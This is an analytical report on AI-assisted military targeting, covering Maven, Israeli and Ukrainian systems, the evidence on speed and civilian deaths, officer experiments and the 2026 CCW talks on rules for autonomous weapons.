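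1. The software gathers data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The software lists the aircraft and other weapons within reach and ranks them, for instance by distance, fuel and time to strike.
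5. A person chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones or satellites show what the strike did.

Much of the time Project Maven saves comes from the first step, gathering data, which needs little AI. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Putting that data on a single map would have helped them even if a person still had to spot every truck. Figures for Maven as a whole therefore overstate what AI adds.

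Language models came later, and in November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site citing the *Washington Post*, Maven and Claude suggested targets in the 2026 war with Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats these figures but gives no error rates.

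Israel has used at least two AI systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender searches data on people to identify suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day.

Ukraine's software is closer to a shared map with a calculator. Delta collects reports from drones and soldiers, Kropyva helps gunners work out their aim on a tablet, and GIS Arta assigns each target to a well-placed gun. Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time between spotting a target and firing from about 20 minutes to one or two. That speed helps in an artillery duel, but there seems to be no public comparison of how much Ukrainian gunners destroyed with and without GIS Arta.

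### What the speed figures measure

In exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the most impressive result for Maven, but an exercise is easier than a war, and some of the saving in staff must come from twenty years of progress in sensors and networks.

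The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, is the largest operation so far to rely on such software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets for the first 38 days.

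*Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian deaths, compiles what the two militaries announced in earlier campaigns. The table adds the Pentagon's later total for Iran and what happened afterwards.

| Campaign | Targets declared hit | Average per day | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months, 2014–15 | 3,000 | 17 | The group lost its last territory in 2019 |
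| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 | Hamas survived two years of war |
| Israel in Lebanon, two months, 2024 | 12,500 | About 200 | Ceasefire with a badly weakened Hezbollah |
| United States in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | 1,000 | 19 | Truce with Washington, but the Houthis later sank other ships |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, 2025 | 900 | 75 | Ceasefire, then a new war within nine months |
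| United States in Iran, first 38 days, 2026 | 13,000 | 342 | Iran was still fighting in November |

CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but Airwars' figures make that doubtful. The American military described that day's firepower as about double that of the first day in Iraq in 2003. Planners can also prepare a first-day target list long in advance, and the pace fell after that day, with the total only a little over 2,000 after four days. Central Command already had Maven when it bombed Yemen in 2025, yet it hit fewer than 20 targets a day. The number of targets a force hits evidently depends at least as much on its aircraft, bombs and orders as on its software.

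The table shows no link between pace and success. In the slowest campaign, the enemy lost all its territory, though this took more than four years and relied heavily on local ground troops.

The pace of strikes did not settle the war in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes Iran in late November as still attacking American forces in the region and effectively blocking the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. The Israeli air force had also run short of targets in earlier wars in Gaza, according to the magazine *+972*, and the Gospel was meant to fix that. Former officials told O'Connor that the American software largely worked as designed. Nobody can say how the war would have gone without it, but the result is evidence against the idea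 that hitting more targets sooner is enough to win.

### Wrong targets and civilian deaths

A detector that is nearly always right can still produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. In an invented example, software scans 100,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and mislabels 1 percent of the other vehicles as launchers. It therefore flags 90 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so about eleven out of twelve flags are wrong.

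Analysts can remove the false alarms, but that takes time. If each of the 1,089 boxes takes five minutes to check, a team of 20 needs about four and a half hours. At 30 seconds each, the team finishes in under half an hour but is much more likely to miss a mistake. Some of the speed that armies report may therefore come from checking less.

Maven's first models were far worse than the one in this example. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, cites Manson's finding that their detection accuracy in new terrain was below 30 percent and sometimes below 10. The models have surely improved since, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published current error rates. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that both declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

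Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful attack, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people in it. In October 2019, during the American raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, the AI system Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two of them died and the third, who gave his name as Barakat, lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim.

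The same investigation compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

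These figures don't support the claim that AI makes strikes safer for civilians, but they don't show that it makes them more dangerous either. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes, and his administration let lower-ranking commanders approve them. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't separate the effects of AI from those of the policy changes.

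It is also hard to isolate AI's effect in Gaza. In 2024 *+972* reported, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, that about one in ten of the people marked as militants by the AI system Lavender were marked wrongly, and that officers often spent only some 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it let software identify fighters and said analysts examined each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting and think the account of such short reviews was probably wrong. They think commanders decided how much certainty to demand, and that the use of Lavender reflected that choice. Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilians likely killed in the first month of the war in Gaza, but strikes under permissive orders in such a densely populated territory would have killed many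 people however the targets were found.

On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of the American coverage, gives this account:

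- Intelligence staff had identified the site as military years before.
- By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
- American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information about possible targets.
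- Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. If these accounts are right, a person probably approved the strike, as retired general David Petraeus believes, but at least some of the people involved wrongly thought the software was doing a certain check. Bad records have led air forces to bomb the wrong building before, and a faster process leaves less time to notice such errors.

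### Experiments with officers and cadets

The US Air Force held three experiments in 2025, called DASH, in which software and military staff solved the same planning problems. An Air Force colonel told Breaking Defense that the software's errors in the first experiment were "on par with human error". In the second, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than the human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes some of the AI's options as bad or nonsensical.

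The third experiment gave the strongest result. Staff from the United States, Canada and Britain planned airstrikes, moved aircraft from a damaged base and protected a drifting warship. They typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that AI tools took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

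Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, but the winning company had reformatted it all for its software beforehand. Writing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

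The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, and the published accounts give no score for the others. They also give no score for officers and software working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. One lieutenant who took part described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

Kahn and colleagues tested how people make decisions when a machine advises them. They surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received an opinion from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random,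 and could change their answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI's advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. These results give some support to the view that training can prevent over-reliance on machines.

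The researchers read the last row as a widespread reluctance to accept good advice, but that reading is doubtful. The cadets' figures are based on 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the total number of easier rounds with advice would be about 524 (236 × 5 × 4/9). Since 516 is close to that total, it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

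The experiment also could not test for what psychologists call errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. Officials describe this kind of mistake at Minab. The participants always answered before seeing the advice, whereas a targeting officer often sees the software's suggestion first. They were also students, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under great stress, did not believe it.

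### Cheap prediction and the case for speed

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They treat machine learning as a cheaper way to make predictions, which they define as filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Cheaper prediction makes good data and human judgement more valuable because prediction needs both, just as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink. They use "judgement" to mean deciding which goals to pursue and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

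| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Machines can decide | People and machines work together |
| **Poor data** | Armies automate too soon | People should decide |

Businesses often have both good data and clear goals, and so do some military tasks such as maintenance and supply. Choosing targets in a war usually doesn't have both, because enemies hide and deceive, and governments disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more people looking after data and deciding how to use the results. They also expect enemies to attack the data and the judgement. They think this makes long, confused wars more likely than quick robotic ones.

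The Iran war fits this argument fairly well. Outdated data seems to have led to a strike on a school, and Washington could not tell from a very long target list which targets would make Iran give in. The bombing of Germany required similar judgement, since attacks on fuel plants and railways were far more effective than attacks on housing. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

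Supporters of the software reply that speed is a decisive advantage. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said a system makes an adversary obsolete if it cuts the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds. In March, Cooper said AI tools helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". A source quoted by Hvylya said Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back by turning weeks of planning into real-time operations.

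This reply is strongest for targets that move. Suppose a missile launcher drives away 20 minutes after firing and an American missile needs 10 minutes to reach it. The staff then has 10 minutes to decide, so it will miss if it takes 15 and hit if it takes eight. Cutting the decision from eight minutes to one adds a margin of safety, but it won't hit any more launchers unless their crews learn to leave sooner. Saving minutes hardly matters when the target is a bridge or a factory.

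Faster targeting could also matter more against an equal opponent than it did against Iran, whose air defences could not keep American aircraft away. This is reasonable, but no war has tested it yet. The closest case is Ukraine, where both armies use digital maps and drones, and the front has moved slowly. Faster targeting looks clearly useful in artillery duels and in hunting launchers, but its effect on whole campaigns is unproven.

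### What governments are spending

The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI without waiting for proof that it improves targeting and planning. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion only in 2025.

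The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is another sign of how much it values these tools. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, although Claude was then the only such model in Maven and officials admitted replacing it would take a lot of work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for classified networks.

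Officials have mostly justified the spending with measures of speed. At a conference in September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, cited the 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". In the same talk he said the Pentagon was not good at connecting its supply chains to sustain a long war, an ability closer to what it has needed since the spring. Maven is now a core part of the wider effort to link all American forces. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found in April 2025 that this effort still had no way to track progress towards concrete goals.

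The Pentagon may have better evidence in classified files. But Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian deaths, doubts that armies are collecting the evidence they would need. He told O'Connor that armies rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, and that without assessing operations afterwards they cannot tell whether the tools make things better or worse.

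## What do the earlier cases suggest for AI rules now being drafted?

Governments discuss rules for autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference gave a group of government experts the years 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the 128 parties put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

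A majority of the parties had wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording shrank during the week:

| When | What the delegates were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same proposal, with all its main terms in brackets as disputed |
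| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

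The new mandate is still slightly stronger than the previous one. The experts previously had to produce only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and now they are to write the instrument itself. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Any party can still block the result in 2028.

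### The draft the experts inherit

The experts will probably start from a report they adopted in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text still describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

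It also lists what the United States, Russia and others got removed. The August draft required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The current text drops all four words, along with the references to ethics and to the weapons' design and development. It now refers only to the law of war instead of international law in general.

*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarizes a *Washington Post* account of the last day of the UN talks on AI weapons. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on the same account, the two countries also removed a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected.

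### What the governments want

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that the existing law of war is enough, though Washington would accept something like guidelines, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the US position had hardened over the previous six months, that Washington had formally lobbied at least six countries, and that Russia, India and Turkey agreed with the United States.

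These governments mention military value mostly indirectly. Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said in November that it was not yet time for new limits and that existing law did not need adapting, according to the state outlet RT. Russia was more open in a 2024 working paper, arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In earlier sessions Israel spoke of the weapons' operational advantages. In a 2018 paper the United States described these advantages as humanitarian, arguing that more accurate weapons would kill fewer civilians. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, said for the record that nothing in the final report should limit research, development or industry, according to a United Nations transcript.

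China's position sounds more restrictive than it is. Since 2018 it has favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it described the weapons it considered unacceptable as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to teach themselves to do more than people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so China would give up almost nothing under a ban on them.

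The pro-treaty states argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that automated targeting needs new laws. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them in November. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. Stop Killer Robots' later count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is higher partly because it includes states that are only open to the idea. Some supporters may want a treaty because they expect the weapons to work. Pakistan, which called for a ban as early as 2013 and has a larger and richer rival in India, may be one of them. Britain seems to have reasoned in a similar way about airships in 1907.

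In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) writes that military advantage and great-power status "appear paramount" in the dispute. The September deletions support this view. If existing law already required everything in the draft, states would have given up nothing by restating it. But at least one deletion can be explained more narrowly. Engineers often cannot explain why an image-recognition model labelled a shape as a tank, so requiring weapons to be "explainable" could have ruled out much of the current technology.

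Russia, the United States and Israel argue that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. That argument also has a precedent in 1907, when the air powers offered an old article on bombardment in place of the balloon ban. Today's law suits autonomous weapons much better than that article suited aircraft, because it covers indiscriminate attacks and excessive harm to civilians wherever they occur. But of the three governments, only Russia is a party to the 1977 protocol that contains the main rules on targeting. The United States never ratified it, and Israel never signed it.

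### Declarations and national policies

The main American policy is a Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023. It requires commanders to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). That month he also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to 谭, but it had published no new version by late September.

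*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee voted that summer to approve rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

Voluntary declarations on military AI have lost support. The main ones come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, says more than 60 countries signed the 2024 declaration, including the United States but not China. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. CIGI dates that declaration to 2025, but SIPRI, a Swedish peace research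 institute, reports that the organizers had postponed the summit to February 2026. In June the United States also stayed away from a UN discussion of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

These declarations were not binding, so governments gave up little by signing them. The fall in signatures therefore suggests a change in what governments want to be seen supporting, and is weaker evidence of how they would behave under a treaty.

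### Five possible rules

The proposals differ a good deal in what they would ask armies to give up.

| Rule | Is the military value known? | Permitted substitute | Can outsiders see a breach? | Can the enemy reply in kind? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems with unforeseeable effects | Low for most armies | Better-tested weapons | Rarely | Yes | Biological weapons, 1972 |
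| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Unsettled, and possibly high for armies short of soldiers | Piloted drones, near the front | Sometimes | Yes | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 |
| Required human judgement | High where radio links fail | Depends on when a person must decide | Hardly ever | Yes, in secret | Submarines, 1936 |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Low against tanks and radars, possibly high at long range | Fixed coordinates | Partly | Yes | Air warfare rules, 1923 |
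| Human control of nuclear launch | Low if a state's forces can survive an attack | Missile submarines | No | Yes, at great risk to both | Blinding lasers, 1995 |

### Systems with unforeseeable effects

The August draft banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says this puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. Armies have their own reason to comply, because a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle may attack one of theirs. American officials had a similar objection to germ weapons in 1969. The rule would probably last, but mainly because it would require little of armies.

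Armed forces have different standards. A government that sends cheap drones against distant cities may not care if a quarter of them hit the wrong target. The Soviet biological programme showed that one power may pursue a weapon that another considers of little use.

Proving that software is predictable is also hard. If a drone makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it attacks the wrong target less than once in 100 times therefore takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and showing less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The result applies only to conditions similar to those in the trials. If an enemy paints his trucks differently, the conditions change, and engineers who retrain the software in response have to repeat at least some of the tests.

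Other governments would not see those tests. Requirements for reliability and traceability would have given them something specific to ask about, so the September deletions matter more for this rule than for the others. The comparison with germs also fails here, because anthrax remains the same agent wherever it is used, while a drone that is predictable in an empty desert can be unpredictable in a town after a software update.

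### Attacks on people

Neither the August draft nor the adopted report contains a ban on autonomous attacks on people. The ICRC wants to add one. Its text would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly the wording the 1997 treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC argues that software would have difficulty recognizing soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, that police forces might adopt the weapons, and that armed groups would get hold of them.

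Autonomous weapons that attack people are also much like mines in military value, because both let a small army hold a long front. Near the front, a pilot with a fibre-optic drone can do much of what an autonomous weapon does, but can fly only one such drone at a time. States that expect an invasion and are short of soldiers would lose the most from a ban. Some of those states have just left the mine treaty, so a ban on autonomous attacks on people might hold in most of the world but fail there.

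A breach of a ban on autonomous drones that target people would be harder to prove than a breach of the mine ban. An inspector who digs up an anti-personnel mine has physical evidence. Two crashed drones can have identical parts even if one was programmed to look for tanks and the other for people, and the file that would show the difference may not survive the crash. An army could also claim that its drone was targeting a motorcycle, not the soldier riding it. The laser protocol leaves room for a similar excuse because it does not prohibit blinding as a side effect of legitimate laser use.

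A rule of "no autonomous attacks on people" would at least be easy to state, and a soldier or pilot could understand it as easily as "no gas". But gas frightened governments more than the weapons they already used. Killing by software probably would not add as much horror, since piloted drones already chase individual soldiers.

### Human judgement

Almost every government accepts that people should exercise judgement over autonomous weapons. They disagree about when, and the military cost depends heavily on the answer:

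| Latest point at which a person must decide | What an army would give up |
|---|---|
| At launch, for an area and a kind of target | Almost nothing |
| After the drone has found its target | Drones that search alone beyond the range of radio or cable |
| Until impact, with the power to call off the attack | Most terminal guidance in jammed areas |

The phrase "appropriate levels" in the American directive covers all three rows. The August draft was more specific, and Human Rights Watch (2026) asked governments to keep two of its points: only a person may change the weapon's target and mission, and someone must be able to deactivate it. The limit on changing targets and missions is easy to build in, but deactivation needs a radio link or a timer, and terminal guidance exists because armies cannot rely on the link.

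For that reason, the rule in the last row resembles the submarine rule of 1936. A drone that must keep contact with its pilot loses its protection against jamming, much as a submarine lost its concealment by surfacing. Armies at war would probably abandon such a rule about as quickly. The rule in the middle row puts armies at less of a disadvantage, and only a small one near the front, where the pilot usually sees the target anyway.

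In a United Nations transcript, one delegate raised concerns about how defence staff would apply some of the proposed edits on human control.

A rule requiring human judgement in AI weapons differs from the submarine rules in two respects. Armies have their own reasons to keep human judgement, since software often lacks the information needed to identify which attacks are worth making, whereas a submarine captain gained nothing from searching a defended merchant ship. But violations are harder to detect. The crew of a torpedoed ship knew whether the submarine had warned them, while the side hit by a missile cannot tell whether an officer studied the target for ten minutes or clicked "approve" after five seconds. If neither side can see whether the other is complying, each may assume it is not, and the threat of retaliation cannot protect the rule.

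### Limits on target, area and time

Earlier CCW drafts confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The chair dropped this limit in 2026, and the ICRC wants it restored. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. The bus is a lawful target only while the army uses it, and software that identified the bus by its shape could not determine whether the army was using it.

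The limit would barely hinder attacks on tanks. Armies can attack a bridge or a factory by its coordinates, so the weapon doesn't need to search for it. The limit would mainly hinder attacks on supplies, because many armies move ammunition and soldiers in ordinary vans and pickups.

Limits on area and time reduce mistakes by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, so it searches 50 square kilometres an hour. If there are 20 civilian vehicles in each square kilometre, it passes 1,000 an hour. If its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target, it makes one mistake an hour on average. If each flight were limited to six minutes, it would average one mistake every ten flights.

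But long searches over wide areas are also where autonomy might add most to what armies can already do. So the limit that best protects civilians is the one that a force with long-range drones would resist most. The jurists of 1923 had the same problem with their list of lawful targets.

Time limits on weapons have a mixed record. A 1907 Hague convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them, but the convention as a whole did little to restrain mining in the First World War. A 1996 CCW protocol set more exact limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Engineers can test mines against those numbers and could test a drone's timer in the same way. Investigators could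 sometimes recover the timer from a wreck. Checking whether the drone had stayed inside a permitted area would be much harder.

### Nuclear launch

The CCW does not cover human control of nuclear launch, which governments have dealt with through statements. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. Russia joined neither statement. The United States had included such a commitment in its February 2023 declaration on military AI, but removed it from the version it opened for endorsement that November.

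The main reason to automate a nuclear launch is fear that an enemy could kill a country's leaders before they give the order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Missile submarines at sea are a good substitute for automation because they can retaliate after an attack without anyone having to decide within minutes.

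People have also proved useful in this role. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government therefore gives up little by promising to keep a person in the decision, much as most armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers, and both rules remain untested.

The promise to keep a person in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons differs from the laser ban because a single failure could be catastrophic and outsiders cannot inspect the command system. The promise also covers only the decision. AI that analyses radar data could give a president a false warning and five minutes to respond without breaking the promise, because a person would still be in control.

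### Where software differs from earlier weapons

Earlier rules covered physical objects, such as gas shells that inspectors can count and dum-dum cartridges that a soldier carries in his pouch. But an army can copy AI software in seconds and change what a drone does without altering its hardware. Software that tracks a truck on video also has civilian uses, just as aircraft also served as airliners in 1922, when the Washington conference gave up on limiting air forces.

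The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, but this did not stop Syria from using chlorine as a weapon. A ban on AI by purpose would have the same weakness and would lack the convention's inspections of factories and stockpiles.

Morrow found that armies comply least with rules that individual soldiers can break on their own. Software has an advantage here because a government can lock a drone's targeting settings so that crews in the field cannot change them. Compliance then becomes a central decision, as it was with gas. But commanders would have to want the lock and trust that the enemy had one too.

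The CCW talks also leave out much of the AI that armies already use. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' earlier draft, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A system such as Maven falls outside that definition because it proposes targets and leaves the attack to a person. The requirement for people to review AI-selected targets came closer to addressing hasty approval, but it was among the September deletions.

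### Acting now or waiting

Neil Renic argues that the best time to restrict a weapon is when it is about to become viable. Before that, governments do not take it seriously, as with blinding lasers in 1986. After that, armies have already bought the weapon, written tactics for it and promoted the officers who believe in it.

In the two clearest cases, blinding lasers in 1995 and bombing from aircraft in 1907, rules were written before the weapon's military value was known, but only the laser rule has held. A leading power feared the spread of blinding lasers more than it wanted the weapons itself, which was not true of bombing aircraft. Writing rules early therefore seems to help only if the leading powers also see more danger than advantage in the weapon.

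One argument for waiting is that nobody has published a sound comparison of hit rates with and without AI, so a rule written now could ban something that would have spared civilians. Its wording could also become outdated, as some of the wording in the 1899 and 1907 rules did. If autonomous weapons turn out to add little military value, governments can easily ban them later.

One argument against waiting for evidence is that armed forces do not stay neutral in the meantime. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon is setting up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Hegseth proposed it. Legro's work on the Second World War suggests that such a command will have a reason to press for autonomous weapons and to expect much of them, whatever the evidence shows. Another argument is that waiting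 may never produce the evidence, since armies keep their error rates secret.

These replies are persuasive for weapons that few armies depend on yet. The moment Renic describes has probably passed for drones that attack radars and armoured vehicles. It may not have passed for autonomous attacks on people, and it clearly has not for nuclear launch.

### Choices in the drafting

An expiry date would attract fewer states than it did in 1899, because some states already fly autonomous weapons and would lose something from the first day of even a short ban. A clause that requires a review but leaves the rule in force unless the parties agree to change it would keep the rule from lapsing the way the balloon ban did. States could put numbers such as error rates and time limits in an annex and revise them every few years. They would also need to decide whether a party can leave during a war, which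 the mine treaty does not allow.

Rules that define a weapon by its purpose or function last longer than rules that define it by technical detail. A rule about neural networks or a particular kind of chip would be out of date before most states had ratified it. But when a rule depends on purpose, a government can always claim a different purpose. The phrase "specifically designed" in the laser protocol allows this, as "sole object" did in the rule on gas. The experts' definition avoids the problem by describing what the weapon does, but the word "lethal" in front of it could bring the problem back if a government argues that its drone is meant to destroy equipment. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, notes that the states that want to keep "lethal" are the same ones that call autonomous weapons necessary for their security.

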